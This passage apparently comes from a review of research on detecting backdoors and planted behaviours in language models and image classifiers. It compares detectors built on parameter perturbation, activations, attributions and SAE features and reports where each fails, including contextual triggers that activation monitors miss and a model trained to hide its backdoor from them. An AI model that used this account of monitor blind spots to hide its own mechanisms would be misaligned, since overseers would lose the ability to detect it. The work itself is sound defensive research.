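A direction in parameter space is sharp if moving the weights along it quickly raises the loss on trusted data, and flat if doing so makes little difference. A hidden mechanism that operates only when a trigger is present does nothing on trusted inputs, so changing the parameters that only it uses should barely affect the trusted loss. In theory, those parameters should therefore lie in flat directions, while the mechanisms behind normal answers should lie mostly in sharp ones.

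Let $\lambda_i$ be the curvature of the trusted loss along direction $i$, and let $g_i$ and $g'_i$ be the rates at which the losses on two inputs change along it. If the Hessian has an inverse and the weights stay close to $w^*$, the covariance of the two losses is approximately

$$\sum_i \frac{g_i\, g'_i}{\beta\lambda_i + \gamma}$$

The sampler moves less along sharp directions, so they get smaller weights in this sum.

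If two directions have curvatures 10 and 0, and $\beta = \gamma = 1$, their weights in the covariance are 1/11 and 1. When a clean input has gradient $(1, 0)$ and an anomalous one has $(0, 1)$, both terms of the covariance are zero, so the correlation is zero too. In practice, gradients have components in both kinds of direction. With a clean gradient of $(1, 0.1)$ and an anomalous one of $(0.1, 1)$, the covariance is $0.1/11 + 0.1 \approx 0.109$, the variances are about 0.101 and 1.001, and the correlation rises to about 0.34. Over 90% of that covariance comes from the flat direction, where the clean gradient is small but the parameters move further.

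Averaging over the trusted set can cancel some of this leakage. If half the trusted inputs have gradient $(1, 0.1)$ and half have $(1, -0.1)$, the anomalous input has a correlation of 0.34 with the first half and −0.29 with the second, which average to 0.03. A clean input with gradient $(1, 0.1)$ has an average correlation of 0.90.

Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters, small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. They trained it on clean handwritten digits and then added a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean inputs, but it took the 1,605 sharpest to contain the same share for triggered inputs.

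Keenan and colleagues also derived a condition for detection, assuming that the gradients of any two inputs have the same sign along every direction. The squared ratio of the clean inputs' correlation with trusted inputs to the triggered inputs' correlation with them must exceed 1. In the small classifier this squared ratio was 1.15, so under the assumption the clean correlation would be only about 7% higher. The actual signs increased the gap, because clean and trusted gradients tended to agree in sharp directions while triggered and trusted gradients showed almost no consistent agreement. The division into sharp and flat directions therefore accounts for only part of the difference even in this classifier, and they note that larger models may behave differently.

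Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) provide some independent support in *The Loss Kernel*. If two tasks rely on completely separate weights, their losses should have zero covariance. The researchers tested this on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. Covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. However, the two tasks used separate input vocabularies, which guarantees some separation, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the model's mechanisms were otherwise independent. Problems that divide zero by another number also formed a small cluster apart from the other divisions, so a harmless special case can look like a different mechanism.

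In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied text memorised by the language model OLMo-2 7B. For each memorised passage, the loss curves sharply along certain directions in the model's weights. These directions differ between passages, so they look flat once the curvature is averaged over a lot of text. When they removed the flattest components from some of the MLP weights in three layers, exact recitation of one set of memorised passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, while performance on logical reasoning stayed between 95% and 106% of its original level. This result fits the argument because a backdoor, like memorised text, is used by only a narrow set of inputs.

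But the same edit reduced arithmetic performance to between 66% and 74% of its original level, and factual recall without a source text to between 74% and 86%. Performance fell most on rare facts. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive, for example, fell by 78%. If normal arithmetic and obscure facts depend on flat directions too, a detector that looks for anomalies there may raise false alarms on them. A trusted set with plenty of arithmetic should reduce the problem, because flatness depends on the data used to measure it, but covering every obscure fact is much harder. Merullo and colleagues weren't testing anomaly detection, so we don't know how often such false alarms would occur.

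### Backdoors in language models

For their main language-model tests, Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The simple trigger is the fixed tag, and the contextual trigger is the software engineer's biography. Both make the model output the hostile sentence.

The table gives AUROCs for test cases in which the model behaved as trained. The number of examples is how many the model had been fine-tuned on. "Rescaled" is Müller and Hein's version of the Mahalanobis distance, which removes differences in vector length.

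| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Mahalanobis | Rescaled Mahalanobis | Perturbed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, simple | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, simple | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Llama, simple | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, simple | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Llama, simple | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
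| Gemma, contextual | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |

Once a model had thoroughly learned the simple trigger, raw activations worked nearly as well as the new method. With the contextual trigger, the distance computed on activations performed about as well as guessing, even though the model followed its planted rule in at least 97% of cases. The new method also worked on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors.

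The comparison with raw activations was reasonably fair. The baselines were given the same clean data, used shrinkage, and combined scores from eight layers. Keenan and colleagues also tried TED, a detector that follows an input from layer to layer, and an autoencoder on activations. But the comparison didn't include a detector based on sparse autoencoder features or attribution patching, so it doesn't show whether perturbing parameters works better than either.

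It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the mechanism. In every anomalous case, the method measures the loss on the same hostile sentence, while on trusted inputs it measures the loss on helpful answers. The losses could move differently just because the model is producing different text. Harmless prompts that ask the model to print the hostile sentence would be a useful control. The same doubt applies to a model with two backdoors. Its triggered cases formed two separate clusters, but each backdoor also produced its own sentence.

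One test on an image classifier avoids this difficulty. Keenan and colleagues used backdoors that all target the same class and added triggered images to the trusted set. The AUROC of the average correlation fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger they were trying to detect, but only to 0.983 when 5% contained a different trigger. This suggests that the correlations partly reflect the particular trigger.

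### Quirky arithmetic

In an appendix, Keenan and colleagues apply the method to one of EleutherAI's quirky models. The model judges whether a sum is correct, and Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the answer, so 12 + 14 = 36. The trusted set contains only Alice's cases. The model answers "True" or "False" for both characters, so the kind of text it produces no longer reveals the anomaly.

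The method separated Alice's cases from Bob's perfectly (AUROC 1.0). In a two-dimensional map of the correlations, the cases grouped first by answer and then by character. This is the best evidence that the method can detect more than unusual outputs.

But this result isn't evidence of an advantage over raw activations. Keenan and colleagues report no baseline for the test, and raw activations already scored above 0.96 on all five arithmetic datasets in Johnston and colleagues' Llama experiments. The test was also easier than those experiments, because it used only two names and its questions were no harder than those in training. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that more varied names made detection harder on some datasets.

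The perfect score also comes from offline detection, which did better than online detection in EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* too.

The grouping by answer suggests a problem in cases like Christiano's diamond, where two mechanisms give the same output. A perturbation that makes "True" less likely in general raises the loss on every "True" answer, whichever mechanism produced it. When Keenan and colleagues build their offline map, they ignore direct links between inputs with the same predicted class, because a change to that class's bias affects all of them alike. For language models, their online detector uses the average correlation without such a correction. If the normal and anomalous mechanisms share the final steps that produce the answer, the anomalous case will look more normal than it should.

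### Sensitivity to content

Unfamiliar content can also cause a low correlation. In Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, Kreer and colleagues found that the losses on two tokens were most strongly correlated when the tokens were translations, synonyms or alternative spellings of each other, such as "3" and "three". In an image classifier, Adam and colleagues found strong correlations between pictures with similar colours, textures or shapes.

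We would expect this if a model uses the same parameters for related content. It also means a harmless input on a new topic may have a low correlation with every trusted input, much as it may have a large Mahalanobis distance in activation space.

Keenan and colleagues tested their method on unfamiliar images and took its success as a sign that it generalises. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the method detected images from similar datasets with an AUROC of 0.865, while comparing activations with their nearest neighbours gave 0.906. So the method reacts to unfamiliar inputs, though somewhat less than a good activation-based detector. Keenan and colleagues didn't test how it responds to harmless changes in a language model's inputs, such as the translated conversations that caused many false alarms for Feng and colleagues.

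### Backdoors in image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues also ran the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, using seven kinds of attack and four datasets. They report a defence effectiveness rating,

$$\frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}) + 1}{2}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the reduction in the attack's success rate and $\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$ is the loss of accuracy on clean images. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts attack success from 98% to 5% at the cost of four points of accuracy scores 0.945. Clean images that the detector rejects count as errors.

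The best online variant, which uses the concordance coefficient, averaged 0.93, and the best of seven existing defences averaged 0.83. Much of this lead comes from the new method's consistency across datasets, since different existing defences do well on different datasets. On CIFAR-10 alone, the best existing defence scored 0.931, against 0.938 for the new method. Using the plain average correlation instead of the concordance coefficient lowered the overall score to 0.89.

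Keenan and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise the rating, which a real defender couldn't do because it requires knowing which images contain the trigger. They did the same for the two existing defences that also reject individual images. The results for the other five defences came from a public leaderboard and used default settings. These comparisons show that the method is a strong backdoor defence, but they reveal little about the choice of representation because none of the seven existing defences scores activations with the Mahalanobis distance.

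### Cost and a two-stage detector

Scoring an input requires running it through every perturbed version of the model. With 1,000 versions, this took Keenan and colleagues about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 8B on an H100, a high-end GPU. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. On an image classifier, the results were unstable with fewer than 100 versions but changed little beyond 250. If this also holds for language models, using 250 versions could cut the time by about three quarters.

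Their timings come from experiments that evaluated all the test inputs during a single sampling run. If inputs arrive one at a time, the defender has to repeat the run for each input or store the perturbed weights. For an eight-billion-parameter model with two bytes per parameter, 250 full copies would take about 4 terabytes.

Choosing the sampler's settings is another practical problem, because a defender with no known anomalies can't tune them by measuring AUROC. Keenan and colleagues found that performance was stable across a wide range of settings, but they tested this on one backdoored image classifier and used different settings for the language models. Kreer and colleagues note that the best settings aren't well understood, especially for language models.

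Because the test is slow, Keenan and colleagues suggest a two-stage detector, in which a fast activation monitor with a low threshold selects the inputs to test. If the monitor selected 10% of inputs, the average time per input for Llama would drop to about 2.6 seconds.

The compute saved by a two-stage detector depends on how well activations reveal the anomaly. Suppose the monitor's scores for normal and triggered inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread. At an AUROC of 0.943, as for the fully learned simple trigger on Gemma, catching 95% of triggered inputs would mean passing about 28% of normal ones to the more compute-intensive second test. At 0.554, as for the contextual trigger, it would mean passing on about 93%. The detector would then save almost no compute in the case where the second test is most useful.

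## Do features or attributions reveal changes that raw activations miss?

EleutherAI's researchers tested detectors based on raw activations, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and attributions on the same "quirky" models, which had a planted behaviour. Attributions detected the behaviour in two cases where raw activations did little better than guessing. But activations did better in another case, and attributions were no better on average. SAE features detected nothing that activations missed, though they had very little chance to in this test.

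To build the first detectors for quirky models, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained a probe on each layer to predict the model's output on Alice's easy questions, then looked for anomalies in the probes' predictions. These detectors had an average AUROC of 0.94 and were nearly perfect on almost all datasets where the model behaved significantly differently for Bob. The same method did significantly worse when EleutherAI replaced the names Alice and Bob with many names, even though a good probe ought to ignore the name, so EleutherAI went on to try other representations.

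The 2023 paper also gives some support to the idea behind attributions, that a quirky model might compute both characters' answers and choose between them. A probe trained with correct labels could recover the correct answer from the model's activations almost as well on Bob's prompts as on Alice's, so the model seems to still represent the correct answer when it outputs Bob's.

### The comparison

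Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each dataset. They report detection results for five arithmetic datasets (addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition and squaring) and five others (city populations, hemispheres, science questions, sentiment and natural language inference). They call the experiments exploratory, and the work appeared as a workshop poster.

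They scored activations, attributions and probe shift with both the local outlier factor (LOF) and the Mahalanobis distance. The attributions are the effects of mean-ablating attention heads. They tried SAE features only on Llama, scoring them by the number of newly active features or by the diagonal Mahalanobis distance. The table gives average online AUROCs, with each detector's scores combined across layers.

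| Representation | Scoring rule | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | LOF | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Raw activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attributions | LOF | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attributions | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | LOF | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| SAE features | Newly active features | not tested | 0.737 |
| SAE features | Diagonal Mahalanobis | not tested | 0.729 |

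With LOF on Mistral, the three representations score within 0.006 of one another, and their order is misleading because the scores don't cover the same datasets. Johnston and colleagues ran attributions and probe shift on all ten datasets but activations on only nine. The missing dataset, squaring, is an easy one on which attributions scored 0.966 and probe shift 0.976. Without it, probe shift drops to 0.838 and attributions to 0.837, both below activations at 0.846.

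The Mahalanobis results are harder to interpret because two reports of what appears to be the same test disagree. For raw activations on Mistral, the score is 0.816 in the paper but 0.871 in EleutherAI's 2024 blog report, where it is the highest average of any online detector. The paper omits this detector's layer-combined scores on individual datasets, so we can't tell where the difference arose. For attributions on the hemisphere questions, the Mahalanobis AUROC is 0.666 in the blog report and 0.814 in the paper. With discrepancies this large, a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between representations means very little.

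On Llama, switching the scoring rule from LOF to the Mahalanobis distance reduced detection performance much more for attributions than for activations, possibly because trusted attributions don't form a single cluster. EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's attributions also suggested that a more sophisticated scoring rule might help. In one plot of first-layer effects on the city-population questions, normal and anomalous cases were clearly separated. EleutherAI were surprised that LOF didn't do better there, since both LOF and the plotting method depend on which points are neighbours.

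Activations performed clearly better when detectors could also use the unlabelled test batch. In the blog report, the quantum entropy score averaged 0.936 on Mistral's activations, compared with 0.864 for the best version of probe shift and 0.840 for the best version of attributions. Designers who can wait to collect a batch of similar anomalies therefore have less reason to compute attributions.

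The averages are much the same if we keep only the questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer. With LOF, Mistral's scores on these questions were 0.841 for activations, 0.844 for attributions and 0.860 for probe shift, and Llama's were 0.763, 0.747 and 0.753. This is encouraging for cases like Christiano's diamond, but no representation scored highest on both models.

Johnston and colleagues also tried two detectors on Mistral that don't compare a case with trusted ones. For the first, they trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then used its output as the anomaly score. It averaged 0.642, scoring well on city populations (0.912) and hemispheres (0.842) but poorly on addition (0.408). The second repeated the question after suggesting that the answer was no, and measured how much the model's answer changed. It averaged 0.506, about the same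 as guessing.

### Which models had learned the faulty rule?

The averages include models that hadn't learned the planted behaviour, and Johnston and colleagues give two inconsistent lists of these failures. When describing fine-tuning, they list modular addition for Mistral, and the science and hemisphere questions for Llama. Their results add NLI for Llama. EleutherAI's second blog report also has the longer list for Llama.

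The first list seems to come from watching the losses during training, and the second from behaviour on test questions. How we measure that behaviour can also matter. For each character's prompts, we can subtract the model's loss on that character's answers from its loss on the other character's answers. The paper averages the two differences, while the blog report takes the smaller one. Suppose the difference is 1.6 on Alice's prompts and −0.2 on Bob's, so the model still slightly prefers Alice's answers on Bob's prompts. The minimum of −0.2 shows that fine-tuning didn't work, whereas the average of 0.7 makes it look successful.

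Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded models without the planted behaviour, but their published averages match their tables only with those models included. Leaving out the three Llama models without the behaviour raises Llama's LOF averages to 0.843 for activations, 0.829 for attributions and 0.848 for probe shift. The average for the count of newly active SAE features rises to 0.846. Most of the apparent advantage of activations on Llama therefore came from datasets with nothing to detect.

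On modular addition, Mistral showed little of the planted behaviour, yet LOF on its activations scored 0.999. The detector may have picked up the difference between the two groups of names, or the model may have represented Bob's rule without using it much in its answers. A detector can apparently score almost perfectly without a corresponding change in how the model produces its answer. The same may be true of some of the other near-perfect arithmetic scores, so they are weak evidence that a representation reveals changes of mechanism.

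### Where the detectors disagree

The gaps between representations are much larger on individual datasets. The table scores activations, attributions and probe shift with LOF, and SAEs by the number of newly active features. The arithmetic row averages four datasets and excludes squaring.

| Dataset | Mistral activations | Mistral attributions | Mistral probe shift | Llama activations | Llama attributions | Llama probe shift | Llama SAE features |
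|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.887 | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.541 | 0.496 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.409 | 0.488 | 0.659 | 0.741 | 0.454 |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.978 | 0.581 | 0.479 | 0.484 | 0.481 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.941 | 0.583 | 0.537 | 0.528 | 0.501 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.457 | 0.572 | 0.410 | 0.362 | 0.455 |
| Arithmetic | 0.998 | 0.935 | 0.967 | 0.980 | 0.930 | 0.945 | 0.997 |

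The best case for attributions is Mistral on NLI, where they scored 0.957 and activations scored close to chance. The scoring rule doesn't explain this gap, because attributions also scored 0.908 with the Mahalanobis distance, compared with 0.568 for activations in the blog report. The advantage doesn't depend on Bob disagreeing with Alice either, since attributions with LOF in the blog report scored 0.930 on the questions where the two agree and 0.925 on NLI overall.

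Mistral's activations must contain the difference, since they determine the attributions. Quantum entropy, which uses the test batch as well as the trusted set, detected some of it from activations, scoring 0.814. But when detectors used only the trusted set, the difference was much easier to detect from attributions.

It is less clear what the attributions detected. They estimate effects on the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. If Mistral were systematically more or less confident on Bob-like prompts, the effects could be unusually large or small even without a new mechanism. EleutherAI found that Mistral was confidently wrong unusually often on the non-arithmetic datasets. A simple check is to use the logit difference itself as the anomaly score, but neither the paper nor the blog reports include such a detector.

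Attribution methods did better than activations in one other case, Llama on sentiment. Probe shift scored 0.741 and attributions 0.659, while activations scored 0.488. EleutherAI took this as evidence that attribution patching can work where activations don't, but added that it usually doesn't.

The result depends heavily on the scoring rule. The same attributions scored only 0.322 with the Mahalanobis distance instead of LOF, so most normal cases looked more anomalous than the planted ones. Raw activations reached 0.789 with quantum entropy, higher than any online detector that combined layers. So the change was present in the activations, but hard to detect using trusted data alone.

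On Mistral, activations scored 0.658 on the sentiment questions, higher than attributions (0.432) and probe shift (0.409). The blog report gives similar overall scores and also splits them by whether Alice and Bob agreed. Attributions with LOF scored 0.534 where they agreed and 0.318 where they disagreed. So when Bob's rule led to a different answer, its effects tended to look more like the trusted ones than Alice's did on equally hard questions.

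Attributions therefore worked better in one model and activations in the other, even though the kind of question was the same. A designer who knew only that the model would be judging sentiment couldn't have predicted which to use.

Llama had also learned Bob's rule on the population questions, but no representation revealed it. Quantum entropy didn't help either, with a combined score of 0.538. Keenan and colleagues' parameter-based method might do better, but they don't report testing it on these questions.

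Johnston and colleagues compared individual layers and found a number of cases in which activations did no better than chance and attributions did modestly better. The reverse was much less common. Attributions may therefore be useful as a second check where activations fail, though a detector only modestly better than chance would raise many false alarms. EleutherAI concluded in its summary of the first blog report that none of the new methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

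### Do the detectors succeed on the same datasets?

Johnston and colleagues also plotted the AUROC of one detector against that of another, with one point for each dataset and layer. AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with those for LOF on activations and 0.99 with those for the count of newly active SAE features, but only 0.60 with those for LOF on attributions. They suggest that most detectors that ultimately depend on activations make the same distinctions, while attributions offer a somewhat independent signal.

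These correlations measure only whether two detectors do well on the same datasets and layers, not whether they flag the same inputs. Two detectors could both score 0.8 on a dataset and miss entirely different anomalies. To find out, we would need to correlate their scores on individual inputs within each dataset.

The SAE comparison also covers fewer layers and only Llama. There, activations and SAE features both do very well on arithmetic and poorly on everything else. The results of any two detectors with this pattern will be highly correlated, even if the detectors have little else in common.

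We can check this using the layer-combined scores in the paper's tables. Across Llama's ten datasets, the scores for Mahalanobis distance on activations have a correlation of 0.99 with those for the SAE count and 0.98 with those for LOF on attributions. On this measure, attributions are hardly more independent of activations than SAE features are. On only the five non-arithmetic datasets, the correlation for SAE features falls to 0.47, but five points are too few to conclude much.

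On Mistral, the correlation between activations and attributions, with LOF for both, is 0.52. Leaving out the NLI dataset raises it to 0.91. So most of the independence in the combined scores comes from one dataset on one model, where nobody tested SAE features. This makes the gap between the correlations with activations, 0.99 for SAE features and 0.60 for attributions, poor evidence that SAE features are redundant while attributions are not.

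### How much can the SAE result show?

EleutherAI's SAEs were a convenient but not very favourable choice for a first test. They were trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so they may have lacked any direction that fine-tuning created for Bob's rules, and they covered only two of the model's 32 layers, 23 and 29.

As with the normalising flow, the datasets left little room for improvement. On arithmetic, where raw activations already gave near-perfect scores, the SAE count scored between 0.986 and 1.000. Llama had learned the planted behaviour on only two other datasets, population and sentiment. On these, the SAE count scored 0.481 and 0.454, and the diagonal Mahalanobis distance scored 0.486 and 0.432.

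Even the population result isn't very informative, because no other detector did well either. Sentiment is the only dataset where we know that Llama's planted behaviour was detectable and that activations, scored online, missed it. SAE features missed it too. That counts against them, but it is only one failure, and the dictionaries were trained on a different version of the model.

Johnston and colleagues don't make this argument, and they report the SAE results as one more case of detectors performing alike. Their results make it unlikely that adding an off-the-shelf SAE will greatly improve a detector for a fine-tuned model, but they are much weaker evidence about an SAE trained on the model under test. Mistral on NLI would have been a better test, because attributions had shown that there were anomalies to detect. SAE features might have failed there too, but a success would have been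 easy to recognise.

The arithmetic results are mildly encouraging for SAEs. Counting new features worked about as well as the full Mahalanobis distance on activations, and it doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix. But both methods were so close to perfect that we can't tell whether this would hold on a harder problem.

### How far apart the two groups are

If Llama had learned Bob's rule for city populations, why was it so hard to detect? EleutherAI looked at how far Alice's and Bob's cases were from each other in activation space. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the mean activations for the two groups of test cases at some layer, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of all the test cases together. The class separation is

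$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

The trace $\text{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the coordinates' variances, so $S$ is the squared distance between the group means divided by the total variance. If the groups are the same size, the difference between their means accounts for a fraction $S/4$ of that variance.

This measure explained the performance of the Mahalanobis distance on activations very well. Johnston and colleagues found no layer with high detection performance when $S$ was below 0.01, and few with low performance when it was above 0.1. For equal groups, those thresholds correspond to 0.25% and 2.5% of the total variance. So the planted difference had to be more than a tiny part of the activations, but it didn't have to dominate them. Llama had lower separation than Mistral, which fits Llama's worse results. The science questions were an exception, with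 poor detection despite high separation, possibly because of the flip in their correct answers.

$S$ doesn't fully determine the AUROC, because it ignores the direction of the difference between the groups. Suppose the activations have 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates with a total variance of 400. If the groups differ by 2 along a direction with a standard deviation of only 0.1, $S$ is about 0.01. But this difference is 20 standard deviations, so it adds 400 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which otherwise averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. The AUROC would be above 0.99. Something like this may explain the three exceptions EleutherAI found, where particular layers of Mistral had relatively high AUROCs despite low separation.

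Calculating $S$ requires knowing which test cases are anomalous, so a designer can't use it to find out in advance whether activations will be enough. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs. The total variance of the logits can be measured without knowing which cases are anomalous, but it correlated only modestly with $S$ ($R^2$ = 0.21), so it doesn't reliably predict whether a detector that scores activations will work.

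How strongly the model had learned the planted behaviour didn't reliably predict how well detection worked either. Johnston and colleagues found that Llama's low detection scores generally went with weak planted behaviour, but on sentiment the behaviour was strong and detection was still poor. EleutherAI attributed Llama's weaker behaviour mainly to less confident answers, and doubted that longer training would strengthen it because they had already trained until the loss on held-out examples began to rise.

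EleutherAI found this discouraging because Llama had clearly learned to behave differently on some datasets where detection was poor. A model could therefore develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it. On Llama, attributions helped only with sentiment, so they were not a general remedy for poorly separated activations. EleutherAI decided to give the work a lower priority until it had a substantially new approach.

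### Combining activations and attributions

Johnston and colleagues report that simple combinations of activations and attributions didn't improve performance, even though the two sometimes succeed on different datasets. They give no figures, so the scores below come from EleutherAI's first blog report, which covers only Mistral. All of them use the Mahalanobis distance.

EleutherAI tried combining activations and attributions in two ways, either joining the vectors before scoring them or scoring each separately and averaging the scores. On NLI, where activations scored 0.568 and attributions 0.908, joining the vectors gave 0.468 and averaging the scores gave 0.909. But across all the datasets tested, the mean was 0.850 for joining the vectors and 0.843 for averaging the scores, both below the 0.871 for activations alone.

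The squared Mahalanobis distance of the joined vector is the squared distance of the activations plus a term for how unexpected the attributions are, given those activations. Each layer has 4,096 activations and only 32 attributions, so the first term contributes far more random variation than the second, which is why joining fails on NLI.

In the earlier example, a change of mechanism adds 50 to the squared distance of 32 attributions, which gives an AUROC above 0.99. If we join these attributions to 4,096 activations that are independent of them and unaffected by the change, the squared distance averages 4,128 on normal inputs, with a standard deviation of about 91. The same increase of 50 then gives an AUROC of only about 0.65. The joined vector still contains all the information in the attributions, but the distance gives that information too little weight.

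Averaging the scores seems to have had the opposite problem. On sentiment, activations scored 0.687, attributions scored 0.404, and the average of the two scored 0.435. On the population questions, the average scored 0.939, much closer to the 0.927 for attributions than to the perfect score for activations. This would happen if the attribution distances varied more from case to case than the activation distances, because the score with the larger spread would then determine most of the ranking.

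Dividing each score by its spread on trusted data would prevent one score from dominating in this way, but the designer still wouldn't know which to trust when they conflict. On Mistral's sentiment questions, attributions did worse than guessing, so giving them substantial weight would probably hurt.

We can estimate how much combining the two detectors could help by choosing the better one for each dataset after seeing the results, though a real designer couldn't choose this way. On the nine datasets with scores for both, this would raise the average from 0.871 to about 0.91. The whole gain comes from NLI, so the evidence that a better combination could help is very narrow.

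### Adversarial images

EleutherAI's first blog report also includes a small test on anomalies that nobody planted in the model. These were adversarial images, which an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The researchers compared an ordinary image classifier with a robust one, trained to resist such alterations.

The Mahalanobis distance on activations detected adversarial images with an AUROC of around 0.8 on the ordinary classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on the robust classifier. Scores based on attributions split along the top principal components varied greatly in accuracy from layer to layer on the ordinary classifier, but did slightly better than chance at most layers on the robust one.

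This resembles the pattern in the quirky models, where attributions sometimes retained a weak signal after activations had failed. But the advantage was marginal, and the test used only one classifier of each kind. Activations may have failed because an attacker has to change a robust classifier's input in ways that look more like a real change of content, which would make the resulting activations look ordinary too. EleutherAI didn't investigate this.

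EleutherAI also tested only images designed to fool the classifiers, and none designed to fool the detector as well. Its results therefore don't show whether either representation would detect attacks by someone who knew it was in use.

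## Should a detector score one layer or several?

Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each have 32 layers, so each representation comes in 32 versions, one per layer. Most of the scores compared so far came from detectors that combined layers. Some representations look much better or worse when we score each layer separately.

### Four ways to use the layers

Scoring one layer is the simplest option, but it only works if the designer knows which layer will show the anomaly. In EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations on the city-population questions, the activations at layer 1 formed clusters unrelated to whether a case was normal, but normal and anomalous cases were clearly separate by layer 16. On the sentiment questions, the two groups were still mixed at layer 16 and had separated only a little by layer 28.

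A second option is to score every layer separately and average the scores. An anomaly is then detected only if it raises the scores at many layers, or at a few layers by a lot. For raw activations, computing 32 Mahalanobis distances takes about 540 million multiplications, roughly 7% of the computation needed to process one token. Each covariance matrix still has 4,096 dimensions, so the designer needs no more trusted examples than for one layer.

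Joining all the layers into one vector can reveal unusual combinations that scoring each layer separately would miss. Suppose the two coordinates in the earlier example, with correlation 0.9, come from layers 10 and 20. At the point $(1, -1)$, each layer's value is only one standard deviation from its mean, but the joined vector has a squared distance of 20. However, joining the activations of 32 layers gives 131,072 dimensions. With 1,000 trusted inputs, at least 130,073 directions would show no variance, and scoring one input would take about 17 billion multiplications. Attributions are easier to join because 32 attention heads in each of 32 layers give only 1,024 numbers.

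A detector can also follow an input's path through the model by reducing each layer to one or a few numbers and checking whether the sequence is unusual. Shaheen and Mendelson's method, for example, checks which features follow one another in adjacent layers. A path needs few dimensions, but the detector loses any information that each layer's summary leaves out.

### When averaging helps

Suppose the scores of normal inputs at 32 layers are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1. If an anomaly raises the score at every layer by 1, scoring one layer gives an AUROC of 0.76 and averaging all 32 gives more than 0.999. But if the anomaly raises the score at only one layer, by 3, scoring that layer gives 0.98 and averaging gives 0.65. Taking the highest score across layers gives about 0.86 in this second case, which is a reasonable compromise when the designer doesn't know which layer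 matters.

Scores at different layers of a transformer won't be independent, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If the scores from each pair of layers have a correlation of 0.5, the average in the first case drops to 0.84. Averaging only eight layers would give 0.83, so a few well-spaced layers may capture most of the benefit.

### Mistral and Llama, layer by layer

The table gives AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's raw activations. The first two columns of scores come from EleutherAI's first blog report, and the scores for layer 25 come from Johnston and colleagues. The arithmetic row is an average over four datasets and excludes squaring.

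| Dataset | Average of single layers | Layers combined | Layer 25 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.635 | 1.000 | 0.947 |
| Hemisphere | 0.821 | 0.988 | 0.796 |
| NLI | 0.546 | 0.568 | 0.726 |
| Sentiment | 0.607 | 0.687 | 0.718 |
| Science | 0.477 | 0.595 | 0.384 |
| Arithmetic | 0.891 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Mean of all nine datasets | 0.739 | 0.871 | 0.836 |

Combining layers beat the average single layer on every dataset. In the blog report, it also had a higher mean than any individual layer.

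The largest gain, on the population questions, is probably overstated. It is measured against an average single-layer result of 0.635, but Johnston and colleagues report 0.867 for what appears to be the same test. On the other eight datasets, the two reports differ by at most 0.013. The gain from combining layers on the population questions may therefore be about 0.13 instead of 0.37.

The average layer is also easy to beat, because it includes early layers where the model has done little of the processing needed to answer the question. Layer 25 is a harder comparison, and it beat the combined score on NLI and sentiment. NLI was the best case for attributions, but the layer 25 result shows that activations also contained a usable, though much weaker, signal there.

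Combining layers helped even more when the detector could use the unlabelled test batch. With quantum entropy on Mistral's activations, combining layers raised the AUROC from 0.746 for the average layer to 0.975 on sentiment, and from 0.630 to 0.814 on NLI.

The results for online detection on Llama are less encouraging. Based on figures from Johnston and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.706 for a typical layer and 0.741 with the layers combined, but 0.769 for layer 10 alone.

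### "Best layer" scores need labels

For each method, EleutherAI chose the layer with the highest average AUROC across all the datasets. Computing AUROC requires labels that the designer of a real detector wouldn't have, so a "best layer" score shows how well a method could do if the designer already knew which layer to use.

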